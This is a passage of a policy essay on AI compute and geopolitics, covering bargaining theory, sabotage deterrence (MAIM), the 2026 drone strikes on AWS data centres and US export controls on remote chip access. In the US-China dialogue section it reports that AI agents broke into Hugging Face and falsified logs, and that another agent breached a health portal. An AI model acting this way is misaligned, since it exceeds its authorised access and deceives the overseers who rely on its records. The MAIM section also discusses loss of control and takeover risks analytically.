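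There is some sign of this. The US allows licensed sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a chip one step below its best. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that Chinese buyers have ordered few of them because China is trying to develop its own chips. Waltz would expect that, but so would Kindleberger if the dominant supplier had proved unreliable. Bessent also thinks China is "probably many years behind", so a balance in chips may be a long way off.

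American officials use the phrase "balance of power" to mean a balance that must favour one side, which is closer to Gilpin's dominance than to Waltz's two equals. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, said on 1 December that Washington insists on a "favorable balance of power" in the Indo-Pacific, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

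There have been too few dominant states to settle the dispute from history. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly, as Waltz would expect of two great powers, but their nuclear weapons may explain that just as well.

### When a shift in power starts a war

James Fearon's "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995) examines why states fight instead of settling. War destroys things, so there should always be some peaceful division that both sides prefer to fighting. One of his explanations is that a state whose power is growing can't commit to respecting that division later.

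Suppose states A and B are in dispute over a prize worth 1 in each period, for one period now and three later. B would win a war now with probability 0.5, but only with probability 0.1 once A has grown stronger. War costs each side 0.1, once, and the winner keeps the prize for every remaining period. If B fights now, it can expect

(0.5 × 4) − 0.1 = 1.9

If B keeps the peace, it can get at most the whole prize now, worth 1. Later, A could expect (0.9 × 3) − 0.1 = 2.6 from a war, so A will never leave B more than 3 − 2.6 = 0.4. Peace gives B at most 1.4 in total, so B fights.

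Both sides would do better to split the prize equally in every period, which would give each 2, than to fight a war from which each expects 1.9. But once A is strong, it can do better by breaking the agreement, and B knows that. B may therefore attack even if it is neither greedy nor mistaken about the odds.

Peace is possible if the shift is smaller. If B's later chance of winning falls only to 0.4, A can expect (0.6 × 3) − 0.1 = 1.7 from a later war, so it would let B have up to 1.3. Adding the 1 that B can get now, B can get up to 2.3 from peace, more than the 1.9 it expects from fighting. B does better by fighting now only if its later chance of winning would fall below about 0.27.

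The result depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that a war settles who gets the prize in all the remaining periods. If it settled only the present one, B would still be weak afterwards and would have no reason to fight. The second is that A can't bind itself, for example by accepting inspectors or giving B some control over A's chips. Even under these assumptions, a peaceful deal would be possible if war did more than 0.35 of damage to each side, which is less than a tenth of the whole prize. A nuclear war would do far more damage than that, which is a good reason to doubt that the United States or China would deliberately start one over compute.

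On this theory, the size of a country's share of compute matters less than how fast it is changing and whether the loss would be permanent. In the earlier calculation, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute was about ten months behind. A gap that long would cut a country's chance of winning a war from 0.5 to 0.1 only if the leader used those months to gain something the follower could never match.

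Promises are also less reliable than they seem. Colby said in the same discussion, "We are not pursuing the strangulation of China." He may well mean it, but a later American government with a larger lead could change its mind. In Fearon's example, B likewise fears what A will want to do once it is stronger.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, describe in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) how a lead in AI might become permanent. They imagine a developer making 10,000 copies of an AI system that does world-class AI research and letting the copies design their successors. If this made progress ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year. The country that controlled the resulting AI might discover weapons that no rival could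 resist, such as a means of locating every nuclear submarine. If it lost control of the AI, every country would be in danger.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rivals will sabotage a state's project to dominate through AI before they find out how it turns out. Because every state expects this, they argue, none will dare to bid openly for dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which neither side can attack without being destroyed. They believe MAIM already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

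A rival would begin with spying. It might then get an insider to tamper with the training data, or have hackers quietly degrade the training run. The model for such covert sabotage is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear enrichment equipment. The rival could escalate to open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then to missiles, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI. A country could try to protect its chips by putting them deep underground, but spies and hackers could still get in. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that construction would also take three to five times as long and that the whole project would cost several hundred billion dollars.

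In Fearon's example, B can do better by sabotaging A than by going to war. Suppose sabotage reduces B's payoff by 0.1 but keeps its later chance of winning at 0.4. B can then get up to 2.3 − 0.1 = 2.2 without a war, compared with 1.9 by fighting. This works only if A doesn't retaliate and B can still sabotage A next year. If A's growing lead will soon let it block every intrusion, B is again under pressure to strike before that happens.

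Concentrating compute makes a frontier AI project easier for a rival state to threaten, because its chips are in a few large buildings that satellites can find. Even a country with little compute can make this threat if it has good hackers or missiles. Some developers already link many smaller sites, which makes sabotage harder because an attacker has to find and disable more of them.

Critics doubt that rivals could tell which project to sabotage. Barnett and Scher write that a standoff based on sabotage is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can disrupt it. From outside a data centre, 10,000 AI systems doing research might look much like a chatbot serving customers. Hendrycks and colleagues argue in their original proposal that spying on most AI companies takes only one undiscovered flaw in an iPhone or in Slack, a workplace messaging program. But a state that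 relied on a flaw in Slack could lose its access with the next update. Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest that states use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, which AI systems could carry out without revealing company secrets, though they call this idea "speculative".

It is harder to set the threshold at which an AI project justifies sabotage. Everyone would notice a nuclear explosion, but AI improves through many small releases, and no single one is obviously a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree in advance on the steps of escalation, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. Their example ladder ranks the saboteur's actions, from spying to bombing, but doesn't specify what AI project would justify each one. They list defining thresholds among the "wicked problems" that have no final technical solution.

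*Superintelligence Strategy* also states that a project can expect sabotage if any rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk. This is a form of the unilateralist's curse. If each of five rivals has an independent 5% chance per year of wrongly judging a harmless project to be an unacceptable risk, the chance of a mistaken attack is about 23% a year, compared with 5% for a single rival. Spreading the ability to sabotage among more states makes a bid for dominance harder, but it also makes a war by mistake more likely.

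*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that MAIM works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it, and that there is always "someone who doesn't get the word". A leader who has never accepted the idea might treat an attack on a data centre like any other attack on the country. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that cyberattacks should make bombing unnecessary, and that countries should build large data centres far from cities. They add that training runs often go wrong anyway, which makes sabotage easier to hide. But sabotage that the victim never notices can't deter the next project, though it may slow the current one. And once governments expect hidden sabotage, they may mistake an ordinary failed run for an attack.

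*Against racing to AGI* concedes that an unrestrained race would also increase the risk of escalation, so the objection doesn't show that MAIM is worse than the alternative. The paper also warns that, to stay competitive under MAIM, a state needs AI systems that strongly favour it and police its rivals, and that a small group might use such systems to take power at home.

Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the United States seriously considered this sort of preventive attack in the early 1960s, to cripple China's nuclear programme. It did not attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964. A large expected shift in power was not enough to produce an attack, even though the target was a single programme at known sites.

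### The strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

In 2026, Iran showed that a state can disable commercial data centres. On 28 February, American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and Iran retaliated by firing drones and missiles at the Gulf states, according to *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes* (2026), a Reuters report published by Tuoi Tre News. Early on 1 March, drones damaged data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division.

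AWS said that drones had "directly struck" two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that another had landed near a third in Bahrain and damaged it (Fortune, 2026). The company reported structural damage and disrupted power. Some later accounts, including Kahn (2026), say three data centres were hit, without distinguishing the direct strikes from the nearby one. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reports that AWS expected a "prolonged" recovery. Banking, payments, food delivery and ride-sharing services failed. On 24 March, AWS confirmed a new disruption in Bahrain after drone activity, but Arab News' *Amazon’s cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (2026) notes that the company did not specify any damage.

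Reuters called the first strike in the Emirates the earliest known case of military action disrupting a big American technology company's data centre, according to The Nation (Thailand)'s *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*. The attack supports the premise of *Superintelligence Strategy* that large data centres above ground are hard to defend, although Hendrycks and colleagues had hypersonic missiles in mind and Iran used drones.

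Iran's strikes on AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE support little else in the theory. Iranian state media said Iran targeted the Bahrain site because it supported the American military, according to Torre News' *Amazon's Bahrain data center targeted by Iran for support of U.S. military* (2026). That motive differs from trying to stop a bid for AI dominance. Iran's claim is also uncertain, since the drone in Bahrain landed nearby and may have been aimed at something else. The US military runs an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude on AWS, but *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* reports that the military did not disclose whether the attacks affected its operations.

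Iran was also already at war, so its strike on a data centre is very weak evidence about whether a state at peace would start a conflict that way, or whether fear of such a strike would make a developer slow down. The countries that hosted the data centres had no nuclear weapons. A Chinese missile strike on Indiana would be far more dangerous because the United States does have them.

AWS helped customers move their work to data centres in other parts of the world. A company with many sites can therefore lose a few and keep most of its services running, at least if it has spare chips elsewhere. A developer would find it much harder to replace a single cluster that held most of its training compute.

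### Taiwan as deterrent and target

Chip production is far more concentrated than Amazon's data centres. TSMC makes almost all the leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. In *Silicon Shield* (2001), the journalist Craig Addison argued that Taiwan's chip industry protects it, because an invasion would hurt China, whose manufacturers need the chips, and because the United States needs them too and so has a reason to defend the island.

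For AI chips, export controls weaken the first half of this argument. China can't legally buy the best TSMC-made ones, and it is ordering few of the H200s it is allowed to buy. It still needs many other Taiwanese chips, including those for cars and phones. But the more of a factory's most valuable output goes to China's rivals, the less China loses if production stops.

A blockade could even appeal to a state that was falling behind. Suppose the American stock of AI compute would otherwise triple in each of the next two years, roughly as the world's did in 2025. If a blockade cut off all new chips, the United States would end those two years with a ninth of the compute it had expected. China makes some AI chips at home, so it could slowly keep adding to its own stock. Existing American chips would keep working, and the United States would still be ahead. In Fearon's terms, a blockade would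 stop the shift in power without reversing it. Barnett and Scher include the destruction of chip supply chains among the most extreme forms of sabotage.

Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed another kind of deterrence in "Broken Nest" (2021), in which Taiwan would threaten to destroy its own chip factories if China invaded. This might deter an invader who wanted to capture the factories, but it would not deter one who wanted them destroyed.

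Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States to manufacture more advanced chips at home. This would make American compute less vulnerable to a blockade of Taiwan and reduce what China could gain from one. It would also remove one of Washington's reasons to defend the island. Whether war becomes more or less likely depends on how much chips matter to each government's decision to fight, which outsiders can't measure.

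Peace between states probably depends mostly on things other than compute. The dispute over Taiwan dates from the Chinese civil war, which ended on the mainland in 1949, long before anyone made chips in Taiwan. When Xi Jinping met Donald Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, he urged the United States to "do the right thing" on Taiwan, and Trump replied that it does not support Taiwanese independence, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Chips aren't what the two governments disagree about, though they affect how damaging a war over Taiwan would be and perhaps when one would start.

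Military contacts can lower the risk of an accidental war. The Korea Times reports that General Yang Zhibin, whose command covers the Taiwan Strait, met the American admiral Samuel Paparo in September. In November, Chinese and American officials met once about crisis communications and once about unsafe encounters between their forces. A planned memorandum on preventing accidents has moved slowly, partly because American officials disagree about it.

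### The US–China dialogue since September 2026

The two governments have also begun to discuss AI accidents. On 20 September, Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that each country alert the other to serious AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the talks left out export controls on chips. China's commerce ministry described the talks as the first AI dialogue between the two countries and as part of their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

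After Xi's visit to Washington later that week, both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House refers to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese government refers to AI. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release. *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), from Taiwan's United Daily News, gave 27 November as the date of the next round of talks.

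An incident channel addresses another cause of war in Fearon's article, which is that each side knows things the other doesn't and may have reason to lie about them. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese power company's network, Beijing would have to decide quickly whether Washington had ordered an attack. Such a break-in is plausible because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Australia later accused an OpenAI agent of breaching a government health data portal.

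Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told the US government broadcaster VOA that unauthorised access of this kind would be a likely reason to use the channel. Each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which were serious enough to pass on. The government reporting an incident might not know what had happened, because agents can hide their activity, as those at Hugging Face tried to do by falsifying logs. It could also lie and describe a deliberate attack as an accident.

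Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that Trump and Xi had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. This could help in a crisis if it gave officers time to question a machine's recommendation. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains the agreement. In the Chinese account, Xi said that AI should always remain under human control, which is compatible with Bessent's version but doesn't mention weapons. The two governments haven't explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Counting the chips in a military data centre wouldn't show whether an officer had approved a strike.

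None of these measures limits how much compute either country may acquire, so they don't address the shift in power behind Fearon's example. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese customers abroad, and China objected. Bessent says American laboratories must keep their lead.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that September's modest results may be close to the most the United States and China can currently achieve. One difficulty he sees is that China is close enough to the lead to believe it can catch up. That belief makes China less willing to accept limits, but in Fearon's example it is also a reason to stay at peace, because a state that expects to be stronger later gains nothing by fighting now. The United States would then be the one tempted to act early, because it would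 be losing its lead.

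## Export controls on chips, rented capacity and model weights

While the US and Chinese governments discuss accidents, the United States unilaterally limits China's compute through export controls, which require a government licence before certain goods can leave a country or pass from one foreign buyer to another. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues the licences. In 2022 its controls on AI chips mainly covered shipments to China. By the end of 2026 they also governed who could rent a chip that a Japanese company had already installed in Japan.

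### From the destination to the buyer's headquarters

The first rule dates from 7 October 2022. According to BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), it covered advanced chips, computers that contain them, and some of the equipment for making chips. Under a provision called a foreign direct product rule, it also applied to chips made outside the United States with certain American technology, software or equipment. TSMC's factories use American equipment, so US export law covers the AI chips they make in Taiwan even if the chips never enter the United States.

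A Chinese company could still order chips for a subsidiary in another country, so from November 2023 exporters needed a licence to send controlled chips anywhere in the world if the buyer had its headquarters in a restricted country (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*). The restricted countries are those under a US arms embargo (BIS's Country Group D:5), including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS lists Macau separately but treats it the same way.

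The 2023 revision also changed how BIS measures chips. It now uses total processing performance (TPP), which is

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of each number in bits

An H100 does about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and multiplying 989 by 16 gives a total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,800. Multiplying by the bit length stops a designer from making a chip look more or less powerful just by quoting its speed on shorter or longer numbers.

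These rules governed who bought the chips, so a Malaysian company could buy them and rent them to a Chinese one. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) confirms that restricted companies did rent capacity in Southeast Asia.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last week, the Biden administration tried to manage the spread of AI compute worldwide. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, published in January 2025 and known as the AI Diffusion Rule, sorted countries into tiers. Exporters could send chips to 18 allies and partners without a licence, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. They needed a licence for any shipment to a country under an arms embargo. Buyers in all other countries could import a limited amount without a licence. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence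 “Diffusion” Rulemaking* puts the limit at 26.9 million TPP a year for each buyer, which is about 1,700 H100s.

Companies that wanted more chips could apply to become a "validated end user". According to JD Supra, a company from a favoured country could get one authorisation to build data centres in most of the world, while a company from the middle tier needed a separate one for each country. The rule would have steered the world's large data centres towards companies from the United States and its allies.

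The AI Diffusion Rule also created the first American export control on model weights, under Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091. It covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* notes that BIS could adjust the threshold. Open-weight models were exempt, since anyone could already download them. The control would mainly have affected developers' decisions about which foreign data centres could hold copies of their best models.

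The Diffusion Rule never came into operation. In May 2025, after protests from the industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and promised a replacement, which took eighteen months to arrive. In the meantime, exporters had to work out which older rules still applied. In guidance of 31 May 2026, BIS told them that they still needed a licence for sales to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* explains that this requirement still applied because it predated the Diffusion Rule. In the same guidance, BIS (2026) also assured honest data-centre operators that they didn't have to stop their existing work.

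### The H20 and the H200

The US government also changed its policy on which chips China could buy. In April 2025 it began to require a licence for sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had made less powerful to comply with export limits. That summer it agreed to allow the sales, and Nvidia agreed to give it 15% of the revenue from them.

In January 2026 the US government went further and made it possible to license exports of the H200, a much better chip. Until then officials had presumed that they would refuse such a licence. Under the new policy, set out in the Federal Register (2026), they consider each application for China and Macau on its merits. Total shipments there may not exceed half the amount of the same product that American customers have received. If Americans had received 400,000 H200s, for example, China and Macau could receive up to 200,000. The exporter must also show that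 the sales won't delay American orders or take factory capacity from them.

Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the Chinese importer also had to check its customers, so that companies on American blacklists couldn't rent remote access to the chips. The relaxation applied only to chips going to China and Macau. Officials still applied a presumption of refusal to a Chinese company's data centres elsewhere, so the company had a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Kuala Lumpur.

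### The November 2026 rule, step by step

BIS's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November, the day Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen. BIS's press release (BIS, 2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, an unusual statement for an agency to make about its own regulation. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this statement as a sign that the agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

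The central provision applies to data centres everywhere outside the United States. Suppose a Japanese operator orders 2,000 H100s and plans to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese AI developer. The supplier must first find out who the operator's customers are and who owns or controls them. If the operator can't or won't provide enough information, Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns, BIS will presume that the supplier knew about any prohibited use. (National Law Review (2026) reads this part more mildly, as a warning sign that the supplier has to resolve before it ships.)

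The supplier then counts the compute. A thousand H100s come to 15.8 million TPP, which is over the 12 million limit for restricted companies, so the supplier needs a licence. If the Chinese developer were renting only 700, or 11.1 million TPP, the supplier wouldn't need one under this provision. The supplier can't avoid the limit by splitting the chips between two buildings, because it has to add together "linked data centers" that share their work as a single system. It can't avoid the limit by using a middleman either, because the limit covers compute provided "to or for" a restricted company. That includes renting to, say, a Singaporean firm that trains models for a Chinese one.

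BIS decides applications case by case. The usual licence exceptions don't apply, and neither does the allowance for foreign products that contain only a little American technology. The only exemption is for systems that shops and social media companies use to rank products and posts, and a system that also generates new content doesn't qualify. The operator must provide the compute only for ranking, and the exporter must report the arrangement to BIS.

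The rule continues to apply after the chips arrive. If the Japanese operator had filled its data centre with Japanese customers and decided two years later to take on the Chinese developer, it would need BIS's permission then, even if another company had imported the chips. Operators who were already renting more than the limit to restricted companies on 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* both mistook this deadline for the rule's effective date. An operator who misses the deadline will "face future export restrictions", as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). American officials can't shut down servers in Japan, but they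 can refuse the operator its next generation of chips.

A second provision requires a licence for any controlled AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use, because BIS thinks buyers there are unusually likely to pass them on. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries, and countries that tolerate evasion may face consequences, including restrictions on their exports to the United States.

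The third provision concerns chips that have yet to be manufactured. A Chinese company with a good design might have a foreign foundry make the chip, perhaps claiming that it isn't meant for data centres. Foundries already had to presume that an advanced chip was restricted unless someone showed otherwise. The rule removes two ways of showing this for designers from many countries. Holland & Knight expect immediate disruption for some designers in Israel, which is not on the list of places whose designers can qualify as "authorized".

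Finally, the rule repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, including the country tiers, the validated end users for data centres, and ECCN 4E091, which controlled exports of model weights. The United States therefore no longer has a general export control on weights. An American developer can put a copy of its best model in a foreign data centre without a licence for the weights, though the data centre's owner may need a licence for the chips that run the model.

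### What a company can do with 750 chips

Twelve million TPP is the maximum performance of about 750 H100s or H200s, as TechCrunch calculated in a report summarised by The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Real training runs get perhaps 40% of a chip's rated speed. In 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, 750 chips could therefore perform

750 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10^6) = 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP

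This is about a ninth of Epoch AI's estimate for the original GPT-4. Training DeepSeek-V3 took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which a Chinese company could match on these chips in a little over four months without the operator ever needing a licence for the rental. Matching the estimated training compute of Grok 4 would take the company more than fifty years. The limit therefore stops anyone from training a frontier model at a single rented site but still lets them train quite useful models.

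WilmerHale call the threshold notably low and point out that the Diffusion Rule let companies export more than twice as much without a licence. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Diffusion Rule's figure limited how many chips an ordinary buyer in a country such as India could import each year, and restricted companies got no such allowance.

A tenant could also divide a run among several cloud companies, an evasion that worries Kryś and colleagues. With 700 chips from each of ten unconnected operators, it could do about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, slightly more than training GPT-4 took, before accounting for the efficiency lost by splitting the run. The rule clearly covers an operator who divides a job among its own linked sites, but it may not treat ten separate companies' data centres as "linked" just because one customer combines their results.

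### The United Arab Emirates

Law firms have given clients different lists of affected countries. Holland & Knight include a new licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates (UAE), with an exception for approved companies. Morrison Foerster, A&O Shearman and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) name only the five countries, as does the rule's summary.

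The licence requirement for the UAE appears to predate the November rule. In July 2026 BIS moved the country out of two restricted groups and into a favoured one, and gave its government and approved companies licence-free access to advanced chips (BIS (2026)). Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) stresses that the approval goes to particular entities and not to the whole country. Akin Gump's *BIS Upgrades the UAE from Country Group D to Country Group A* says the July rule "maintains" the licence requirement for everyone else. The November rule reorganised the section that lists requirements by country. The UAE had by then left the groups that the section covers, so BIS probably had to name it separately to keep the existing requirement in force, which would look like an addition to anyone comparing the two versions. If so, an unapproved company in Abu Dhabi needed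 a licence to receive chips both before and after 19 November. The new restriction for the UAE is the limit on renting to Chinese companies, which applies there as it does in Japan.

### Is renting an export?

The law firm WilmerHale questions whether the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has the legal authority for all of these controls. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the government power over exports, reexports and transfers of goods, software and technology, but when a Chinese company rents a chip in Japan, the chip stays in Japan. BIS used to tell companies that selling computing capacity fell outside its regulations, because the seller "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

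BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over remote access. *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (Li, 2026) reports that the House of Representatives passed the bill by a large majority in January 2026. The bill hasn't become law, and it is awkward that BIS asked Congress for this power and then used it before Congress had granted it.

For new shipments, BIS can reasonably reply that export law has long let governments attach conditions on how goods are used. They can refuse to license a machine tool if the buyer would make missiles with it, and by the same logic they can refuse to license a chip if the buyer would rent it to a Chinese AI developer. The reply is weaker for chips that are already installed. When an operator changes customers, the chips keep the same owner and stay in the same racks, so it is hard to call this a "transfer".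 The further the rule gets from a shipment, the more it looks like regulation of a foreign company's services.

BIS also says in the rule that the older licence requirement for restricted companies had always covered cases where such a company was the main remote user of a data centre, with more than half of its compute. It advises anyone who broke the requirement under this reading to report themselves. Morrison Foerster call these claims "contestable", and it is hard to see how an operator who had read the earlier guidance could have guessed that the requirement applied this way. Nvidia seems to have taken the reading seriously. Tom's Hardware report that the company told data-centre operators in November to get at least 51% of their business from companies that aren't Chinese.

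A court may never settle the matter. The 2018 Act exempts decisions under it from most of the ordinary rules on judicial review, so a challenger would probably have to show that BIS had acted entirely outside its powers, and few companies that depend on BIS for licences will want to bring such a case.

### How much have the controls slowed China?

China has about 10% of the world's AI compute and the United States 72%, roughly a sevenfold difference. The earlier formula for how far a follower trails a leader gives a lag of ln 7.2 / ln 15 = 0.73 years, or about nine months. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. The close match may be a coincidence, because the formula ignores distillation and assumes that both countries use their chips in the same way.

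Nobody knows how many chips China would have bought without the controls, but in the formula every doubling of the follower's compute shortens its lag by ln 2 / ln 15 = 0.26 years, about three months. If the controls have halved China's compute, they have added three months to its lag, or six months if they have cut its compute to a quarter. The controls have a larger effect on how much work Chinese AI systems can do, which halves when the number of chips halves. For an army or a police force that wants to run many AI systems at once, this may matter more than a few months' delay.

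Smugglers also get around the controls. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's compute at the end of 2025, and Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's B300 chips, which are more advanced than the H200, were recently found in a data centre used by China Telecom. BIS has published warning signs for sellers, such as deliveries to residential addresses and sudden jumps in orders (Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule*), but these would mainly catch careless smugglers.

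Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre business that buys from Nvidia, is a harder case. US officials have looked into whether it helped Chinese customers get around the controls. The Vanguard USA, again relaying TechCrunch, reports that the government wanted to put the company on the Entity List, a blacklist of foreign buyers for whom exporters need a licence. The case also figures in a dispute over Nvidia's leadership. A headline on The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* links a former Megaspeed executive to more than $7 billion of Nvidia chip sales to China, though this is a press allegation, not an official finding. Whether anyone broke the rules depends largely on where the chips went. Shipping them to China without a licence would have been smuggling under any version of the rules, but keeping them in Southeast Asia and renting them to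 Chinese companies may have been legal until November, unless BIS is right about what its older rule meant.

The new rule makes such cases simpler in theory, but BIS still needs help from host countries to find out who is using chips in thousands of buildings abroad. Malaysia may provide some help, as its trade minister said in November that data centres will have to disclose their AI chip imports and electricity use.

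Critics of the controls usually object that they push China to make its own chips. China is trying to do so, and Chinese buyers have ordered few of the H200s they could now get. But the controls can't be the only reason, because China's campaign to build a semiconductor industry began about a decade ago and the first AI chip controls date from 2022. The controls probably gave Chinese chipmakers customers they would otherwise have lost to Nvidia, while the restrictions on chipmaking equipment made it harder for them to supply those customers. So far the second effect seems larger, since China's chips remain slower and it has few ways to make better ones. That could change. The memory maker CXMT, for example, is aiming for 30% of the world market for ordinary memory chips by 2030, according to Tom's Hardware, though it may miss that target.

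Selling China better chips is supposed to reduce its incentive to develop its own. The weak demand for the H200 suggests that it may be too late for this to work, or that Chinese buyers don't trust a supplier whose government has often changed the terms and may do so again.

### Power over other people's data centres

In the short run, the controls concentrate the use of compute in the United States and among its allies, as intended. They concentrate legal authority even more. By the earlier estimates, the United States had a claim over roughly four-fifths of the world's compute, because the chips were on American soil or an American company ran them. The November rule instead bases authority on the origin of the technology, and American companies supplied over 95% of the AI chips in the Oxford census. Washington can therefore claim some say over nearly all the compute outside China, including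 data centres that foreigners own and run in their own countries for their own customers. However, the rule lets Washington decide only whether certain foreigners may rent more than a certain amount of compute, not what a Japanese operator computes.

Export controls also give some power to American companies. Amazon can bring chips into Malaysia if its supplier files a monthly report, while a Malaysian cloud company has to apply for a licence and wait. BIS has a decent reason for this exemption, since American companies are easier to inspect and punish. But it gives five American hyperscalers, which already own about 71% of the world's AI compute, an advantage over local competitors in five countries where the industry is growing.

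Within the United States, the executive branch holds the power. Officials can approve or refuse each application, and they can notify an individual company that it needs a licence for a particular customer. The Commerce Secretary can bring another country under the rule after consulting one colleague. Congress has not voted for this authority over rented compute, and the foreign operators subject to it can't vote in US elections, although they can submit comments to BIS until 19 January 2027. A cloud company in Jakarta therefore has some grounds to complain of domination, as defined at the start. Supporters of the controls can answer that it would be worse for the Chinese government to control the same chips, which may be true but would do little to satisfy the company.

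Over a longer period, the controls may disperse power between states. If China learns to make competitive chips in large numbers, it will have a supply chain that Washington can't cut and chips to sell to third countries. In May 2025 BIS tried to discourage such sales in advance by issuing guidance on the risks of using advanced Chinese chips. An operator in Malaysia or Brazil that could buy from either side would have much less to fear from BIS's threat to withhold the next generation of chips, though it might have to accept Chinese conditions instead.

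## States that depend on foreign data centres and suppliers

A data-centre operator in Malaysia obeys American chip rules largely because it has nowhere else to buy comparable chips. The economist Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) explains this kind of power. A government that can interrupt trade has power over any partner that would suffer more than its own country from the interruption. The partner suffers more if it gains a lot from the trade and would need a long time to replace it. Hirschman's main case was Nazi Germany, which by 1938 accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's foreign trade, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2% of Germany's. As Akimitsu summarises the argument, a large state can create such dependence by steering trade towards smaller partners, and then exploit it.

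Suppose a ministry pays a foreign cloud company $200 million a year for AI services that are worth $2 million a day to the ministry. If the company cuts off service and the ministry needs 90 days to switch providers, the ministry loses $180 million and the company loses about $49 million in fees, a small loss for a company with $100 billion in revenue. If the ministry could switch in nine days, it would lose only $18 million, and the threat of a cutoff would be much weaker.

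Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman's "Weaponized Interdependence" (2019) extended the idea from pairs of trading partners to networks. Many networks develop a few hubs that everyone uses, and a state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut someone off from it (the "chokepoint effect"). The United States did both with SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks. After 2001 it searched SWIFT's records for terrorist finance, and in 2012 American and European pressure led SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks.

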